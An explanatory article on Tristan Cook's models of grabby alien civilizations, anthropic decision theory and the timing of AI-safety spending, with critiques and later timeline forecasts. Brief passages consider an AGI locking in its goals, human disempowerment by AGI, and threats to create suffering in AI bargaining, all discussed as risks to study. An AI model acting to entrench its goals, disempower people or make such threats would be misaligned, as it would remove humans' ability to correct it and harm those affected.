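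SIA gives the large world odds of ten to one. Someone who uses SIA and counts only their own winnings will accept losses of up to 10, which is the correct limit. Someone who uses SIA and also sees themselves as deciding for all their copies counts those copies twice, and will accept losses of up to 100. SSA with the minimal reference class, which contains only exact copies, keeps the odds even, so counting everyone's winnings gives the correct limit. If the reference class is all intelligent civilizations, SSA favors the small world by ten to one, and the limit is too low, at 0.1 for someone who counts only their own winnings and 1 for someone who counts everyone's.

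Cook ranks the rules on this basis. The minimal class and SIA can each produce the best policy with the right decision theory, and he prefers the minimal class because he thinks one should decide for all one's copies. He says no standard decision theory makes SSA with a wider class work.

To use ADT, one has to decide what matters. Cook assumes that our choices matter most if humanity becomes grabby, and that our influence grows in proportion to the volume it gains. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, then weights each world by its prior probability times

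f_GC × civilizations in our position × volume each one gains.

An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per individual, divides this by the volume that all grabby civilizations hold, on the assumption that populations grow with volume. Cook calls the resulting weight decision-worthiness. The two views can rank the same worlds in opposite orders. In this example the worlds are equally likely, and the second column counts only civilizations in our position that become grabby:

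| World | Civilizations like ours | Volume each gains | Volume held by all | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 0.3 | 300 | 30 | 0.1 |

A total utilitarian should act as if in world B, where each civilization gets less but a hundred of them make the same choice, while an average utilitarian should act as if in world A, where a single civilization determines the average.

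The full model gives the same split. For total utilitarians, worlds where we are alone have 0.2% of the decision-worthiness under all three priors. For average utilitarians, they have 70%, 89% and 94% under the bullish, balanced and bearish priors. These percentages measure how much such worlds should count in decisions, not how likely they are, so someone can think the two kinds of world equally likely and still plan almost entirely for one of them. The results for average utilitarians are also as sensitive to L_max as the SSA results are.

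The total view points to about 40 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of our future light cone. It does not favor very crowded worlds, because each civilization gains less there. The world that Cook describes as having high decision-worthiness is even less crowded, with eight hard steps and about 150 grabby civilizations per observable-universe volume, expanding at 85% of light speed. A grabby civilization that started from Earth in that world would get 31% of its future light cone, against about 0.1% in the world that best fits the evidence, and would probably not see another for some 20 billion years. About 90% of intelligent civilizations become grabby there, compared with 2.5% in the best-fitting world. The difference comes largely from the extra factor of f_GC, which cancels the extra weight SIA gives to civilizations that stay at home.

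Cook finds total utilitarianism more appealing in a finite universe. The universe may well be infinite, though, and then adding up welfare can make every action look equally good. Some proposed solutions resemble the average view, and adopting one would restore the case for acting as if we are alone, unless trade with other civilizations offers large enough gains. He also acknowledges unsolved problems in the family of decision theories that includes ADT. One LessWrong commenter argued that if future civilizations could reach an unlimited region, perhaps by harnessing dark energy, worlds where aliens are almost arbitrarily rare could still dominate our decisions. Cook replied that this might be a "Pascal's mugging", where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit overrides everything else.

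### Simulated copies

Some of our copies might be simulated. Cook estimates that a grabby civilization with the resources of the Virgo Supercluster would need only 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources for one second to simulate as many people as will probably have lived before humanity expands. If grabby civilizations run such simulations at all, most observers like us are probably in them.

Including simulations in the model barely changes the chance that we are alone. Cook tries simulations of a civilization's own past and of other civilizations, with budgets that are either fixed or proportional to volume. Under SIA the chance never exceeds 0.2%, and under SSA it stays between 64% and 95% across the three priors. Including simulations does remove the SIA Doomsday result, because only grabby civilizations run them, so a lower f_GC no longer means more observers like us. A forum commenter replied that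 we would then be doomed anyway, since we would almost certainly be in a short-lived simulation. Cook answered that in a large enough universe we should expect to have unsimulated copies too.

In his main calculation, Cook counts only the copies in civilizations that become grabby. There may be far more simulated copies, but he expects their choices to affect much less. In a later forum comment he generalizes this, saying that people should act as if at least one of their copies is unsimulated and as if they control all their copies. He thinks this rule rarely leads to different choices than reasoning that one might be in a simulation, but he worries about the psychological effects of thinking that way.

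## What does Cook conclude for AI, suffering risks and the use of money?

Cook thinks his results matter most for the design of advanced AI. In his report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he claims that humanity will probably hand control of the future to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by choice or by accident. Some of the AGI's features, such as its values, decision theory or commitments, may then become permanent. Much later, it may meet other grabby civilizations, presumably also run by AGIs. Altruists may therefore be able to make conflict between civilizations less likely by influencing the design of AGI now.

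The argument is strongest for total utilitarians, who on Cook's weighting should act as if we have neighbors. Average utilitarians should mostly act as if we are alone, with no other civilization close enough to fight. The AGI's decision theory could still matter to average utilitarians, because Cook allows that civilizations too far apart to exchange signals might gain from a kind of trade.

### Would early choices still matter?

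Cook expects hundreds of millions of years to pass before a civilization from Earth sees another. He acknowledges that the effects of what we do now could fade long before then, but answers that lock-in could make them last. An AGI that tries to keep its goals and can copy them without error might preserve them for that long, though Cook doesn't estimate how likely this is.

Even if its values last, the AGI may not need our help. It will have had a very long time to learn about other civilizations and how to bargain with them, and if it cares about what we care about, it has good reason to avoid a ruinous war. Cook also raises a version of this worry. Our choices matter only if the AGI settles something early that it later can't or won't change.

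In a short sketch on LessWrong, Cook suggests how that could happen. Cook guesses that agents begin as learners with little self-awareness, become deliberate planners struggling with rivals, and end up following fixed rules without learning much more. If an AGI commits itself before it knows whom it will face, a commitment that looked wise could clash with one made elsewhere. Cook calls the sketch mostly speculation. Still, values and commitments seem more likely to last than mistaken beliefs about aliens, which a capable AGI would correct.

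AGIs built by rival companies or countries could also come into conflict on Earth within years, and many of the same design choices would matter in those conflicts. That seems a stronger reason to work on these design choices than conflict with distant aliens, and it doesn't depend on Cook's model.

### Conflict and trade between civilizations

Cook adds two toy models of what happens when civilizations meet. In the conflict model, each civilization keeps its own territory with probability p. Otherwise, all the civilizations in our future light cone fight over it. The winner gets the volume it would have reached without neighbors, V, and the losers get nothing. The expected volume for a civilization from Earth is

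p × #V + (1 − p) × [#V / (1 − g)] × V,

where #V is the volume it would hold in peace and 1 − g is the share of space that all grabby civilizations end up holding. The expression in square brackets is its chance of winning. Cook concludes that if conflict is likely enough, total utilitarians should bet on being alone.

The chance of winning, as printed, can exceed 100%. Cook measures #V in units of our future light cone. When civilizations fill all of space, the chance therefore sensibly equals our share of the light cone. When civilizations are rare, 1 − g is close to zero and the chance becomes enormous. The table compares Cook's world of high decision-worthiness, which has about 150 grabby civilizations per observable-universe volume, with an invented world that averages one per hundred such volumes. Civilizations expand at 85% of light speed in both.

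| World | Expected share of the light cone in peace | In conflict, with the chance capped at 100% | In conflict, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Nearly empty | 63% | 63% | 1,400 light cones |

Under the printed formula, a civilization with nobody to fight gains vastly from fighting, which changes the bet. If the two worlds are equally likely and civilizations in our position are also 15,000 times as common in the crowded one, a total utilitarian should give the crowded world more than 7,000 times as much weight if there is peace, and more than 4,000 times as much if conflict is certain and the chance is capped. Without the cap, the ratio under certain conflict drops to about two. Unless the code behind Cook's graphs caps the chance, his conclusion probably results more from this slip than from conflict. It could still be right if wars destroyed nearly everything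 the parties fought over, but in the model the winner loses nothing.

The model also assumes that we have equal influence over the future whether or not there is conflict. If we could prevent conflict, as Cook's argument about AGI design supposes, doing so would help only in crowded worlds. In the example, preventing an otherwise certain war would raise each civilization's expected share from 20% to 31% in the crowded world and change nothing in the nearly empty one. Total utilitarians who expect conflict would then have a reason to plan for neighbors.

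Trade gives average utilitarians more reason to act as if other civilizations exist. In Cook's model, a civilization gives up resources that could have raised the welfare of R individuals by one unit, and in return another civilization raises the welfare of x × R individuals by the same amount. Trades with x above 1 are worth making. Cook assumes that x follows an exponential distribution with parameter k (the printed density divides by k where it should multiply, but Cook's percentages are correct). With k = 1, worthwhile trades are available in about 37% of the volume held by grabby civilizations, and returns of at least two to one in 14%. With k = 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%.

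The average gain per unit of available trade is e⁻ᵏ/k, which is 0.37 units when k = 1 and about 9 when k = 0.1. So average utilitarians should bet on neighbors only if they expect very favorable terms. The model probably makes this bet look too good, since the amount of trade grows with the volume that everyone holds and isn't limited by our own resources. A civilization with 0.1% of its light cone would not have enough resources to trade across the rest. Cook also notes that the region open to trade may be smaller than he assumes, because partners need time to hear an offer and reply.

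### The cost of arriving late or never

Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that each second of delay in colonizing space prevents at least 10¹⁴ human lives that could otherwise have existed, because stars burn out in the meantime. Other civilizations could reduce this loss if they share our values, because they would put the resources to good use even if humanity never expanded. Civilizations with different values could increase it by taking space that we would have used better. Cook's point therefore makes delay less worrying only for people who expect both neighbors and shared values. A short delay barely reduces the volume humanity could reach. If humanity expands at half the speed of light, waiting 100 years loses about 0.0000019% of that volume, and perhaps no useful volume, since matter is concentrated in galaxies.

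### What the model has to do with s-risks

Cook's report does not estimate s-risk. It counts civilizations and the space they hold, and its conflict model measures losses in resources, not how often conflict would lead to suffering on that scale. Conflict could lead to suffering because an agent that wants concessions might threaten to create suffering that its opponent cares about preventing, and might carry out the threat. For ways to avoid such failures, Cook refers readers to Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

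CLR's work in 2026 includes research on model personas, the characters that language models take on, and on how harmful traits arise in them. It also includes research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise be. For example, two AIs might agree that if a negotiation fails, they will carry out a harmless substitute for whatever they had threatened. Cook manages CLR, but this is the work of its researchers more broadly, and it doesn't depend on his model of aliens.

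### How fast should funders spend?

Cook's other large model, from Cook and Corlouer (2022), *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, is about how quickly funders should spend the money they have set aside for reducing AI risk. In the model, a single funder controls all of this money and divides its spending between research and influence. Research covers knowledge of how to make AGI safe and the people and tools this takes. Influence means control over how companies and governments develop AGI. Unspent money earns a return.

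With the best-guess inputs, the three stocks change each year as follows:

- Money: dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I
- Research: dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R
- Influence: dI/dt = c(t) × I^0.3 × x_I^0.2 − 0.25 × I

Here r is the rate of return, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The small exponents make returns diminish fast, so doubling research spending in a given year adds only 23% to that year's new research. Influence loses half its value in under three years, and c(t) falls over time as more groups compete for influence.

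Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximize

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−d × t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at date t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a 2% yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

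Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should have been spending between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, when they were spending at most 3%. The table gives the approximate average rates they recommend for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much the best schedule improves U, the discounted chance of success, over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
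|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5–6.5% (2%) |

The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty has opposite effects depending on when AGI arrives. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close, there is no time to save.

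The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know it is coming and can spend much of their remaining money. The main results leave this out. When Cook and Corlouer include an alarm that lets funders spend 10% of their money in six months, U rises by 36%. If funders can instead spend 20% in a year, U rises by 56%. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that an alarm also makes it better to spend faster beforehand.

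In a follow-up that November, Cook replaced most of the fixed inputs with ranges and looked for spending schedules that do well across all of them. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples and assumed an even split between research and influence. These rates still support spending more than the community did, but they are much lower than the 35% in the main result. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reaches a similar figure with a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year even if AGI is expected soon.

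### Objections to the spending model

Cook explained in a comment that the project began with a question about funding to prevent s-risks from AI, a field with more or less one large funder. The published result is about existential risk from AI, which fits the model less well because it has more funders. In the equations, "success" could also mean preventing s-risks, but Cook and Corlouer did not choose their inputs for that question.

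One of the main criticisms from Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropic spending, was that a single best schedule can mislead if a funder controls only part of the money and others react to its choices. The problem then becomes a game between funders. Cook called this a fair point but thought that one big funder was a good enough approximation, since the funders share a goal. He also guessed that the funders' spending did little to change how AI companies behaved.

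Trammell also found errors that he thought serious enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. One is that the value of spending after the fire alarm depends on the unit of money. The model gives research spending an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to represent worse returns. If a funder spends $500 million and the unit is a million dollars, the lower exponent reduces the output from 6.5 to 1.4, as intended. If the unit is a billion dollars, the same change raises the output from 0.81 to 0.97.

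Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that his choice of millions avoids the reversal. He later acknowledged that he had not recalculated the alarm results with a corrected method, so the 36% and 56% gains deserve little trust. The November follow-up does not have this error because it uses the same returns before and after the alarm.

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruism, the movement that funds much of this work, had about $32 billion behind it. That included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month, leaving the estimate out of date. Without his fortune, the money had grown by about 6% a year since 2015, far below the 20% they assumed. Their tests show that slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though it stays above what funders were spending. They also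 found that a funder with much less money should save more at first.

One forum commenter suspected that much faster spending could do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for waste. Such harm can't be represented in the model, where extra spending always adds to research or influence.

### How much do timelines change the advice?

Cook's December 2022 post *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* compares a short timeline, with AGI most likely by 2027, with a medium one, with a median of 2039. Someone certain of the medium timeline who became certain of the short one, and changed their spending to match, would improve U by 20%. A change in the other direction would improve it by 35%, because spending too fast leaves too little for later. The post's summary gives 40% and 20%, which don't match its own calculations.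 Shifts in confidence of less than about 10 percentage points make almost no difference.

Recent forecasts are close to Cook's short timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, who supervised Cook's work on aliens, now leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 sharply shortened its forecasts. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a large deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These milestones may not match Cook's AGI exactly, but the forecast dates are far closer to 2027 than to 2039.

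The December post clearly supports faster spending for a funder who still plans around 2039. But the 20% gain no longer applies, because Cook calculated it for someone who changed plans in 2022 and had several years to act. Under the model's returns to research, spending five years' money in one year produces about 1.6 normal years' worth of research, compared with nearly five if the money is spread over five years. Much of the benefit of planning for a short timeline has therefore been lost.

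Shorter timelines may not make each dollar more valuable either. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the common view that spending does the most good when AGI is near, and separates how likely a timeline is from how much good spending would do if it came true. Cook and Corlouer found that it is rarely best to plan for a long timeline while expecting a short one. The exceptions are cases where success is unlikely at first but would become much more likely after years of preparation.

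In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (July 2022), Cook also advised people who fund present-day causes to shift somewhat towards work that produces benefits quickly. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* (January 2023) examines small gifts that replace money a large funder would have given to the same charities. These gifts leave the large funder with more money, some of which it may not spend before AGI arrives.

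Cook assumed that money would be useless after that, and estimated that gifts to GiveWell's top charities, which Open Philanthropy also funded, were 55% as cost-effective as they seemed. With a median AGI date of 2030, the figure fell to about 35%. He suggested that small donors look for charities slightly below Open Philanthropy's funding threshold, since their gifts would pay for work that might not happen otherwise. The discount would be smaller if AGI changed the world slowly enough for Open Philanthropy to speed up its spending, and Cook's rough adjustment for this added about five percentage points to the 55%.

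### What Cook expects from AGI

In the discussion under *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, on 3 February 2025, Cook guessed that capital would most likely be useless after AGI, which favors giving more now. When a reader asked why, he said he thought human extinction or disempowerment was the most likely outcome. He added, less confidently, that even most good outcomes would look too strange for private wealth to work as it does today. He also thought it silly to spend all one's money at the last minute.

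Another participant in that discussion argued for saving money, because AGI might raise the returns on capital and leave billions of people out of work, so donors who had saved could do more good. This seems right if property rights survive and AGI goes reasonably well for people, but Cook considers that less likely than disaster.

Cook has also suggested splitting "doom" into four outcomes, based on whether humans die out or remain on Earth and whether the future contains much or little of value. An AGI could end humanity's control and still fill space with something worthwhile, or it could leave people alive on Earth while wasting everything else.

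Cook strongly agreed in 2023 that a global moratorium on AGI development would be great, but he wasn't sure that campaigners should aim for one directly. He compared the choice with factory farming, where activists can demand abolition or work for better conditions, and wondered whether slowing the race between developers might be a better target. Greg Colbourn, who was arguing for a moratorium, replied that a loud public demand would slow the race even if it failed. He also thought the comparison was weak, because activists against factory farming can wait another decade.
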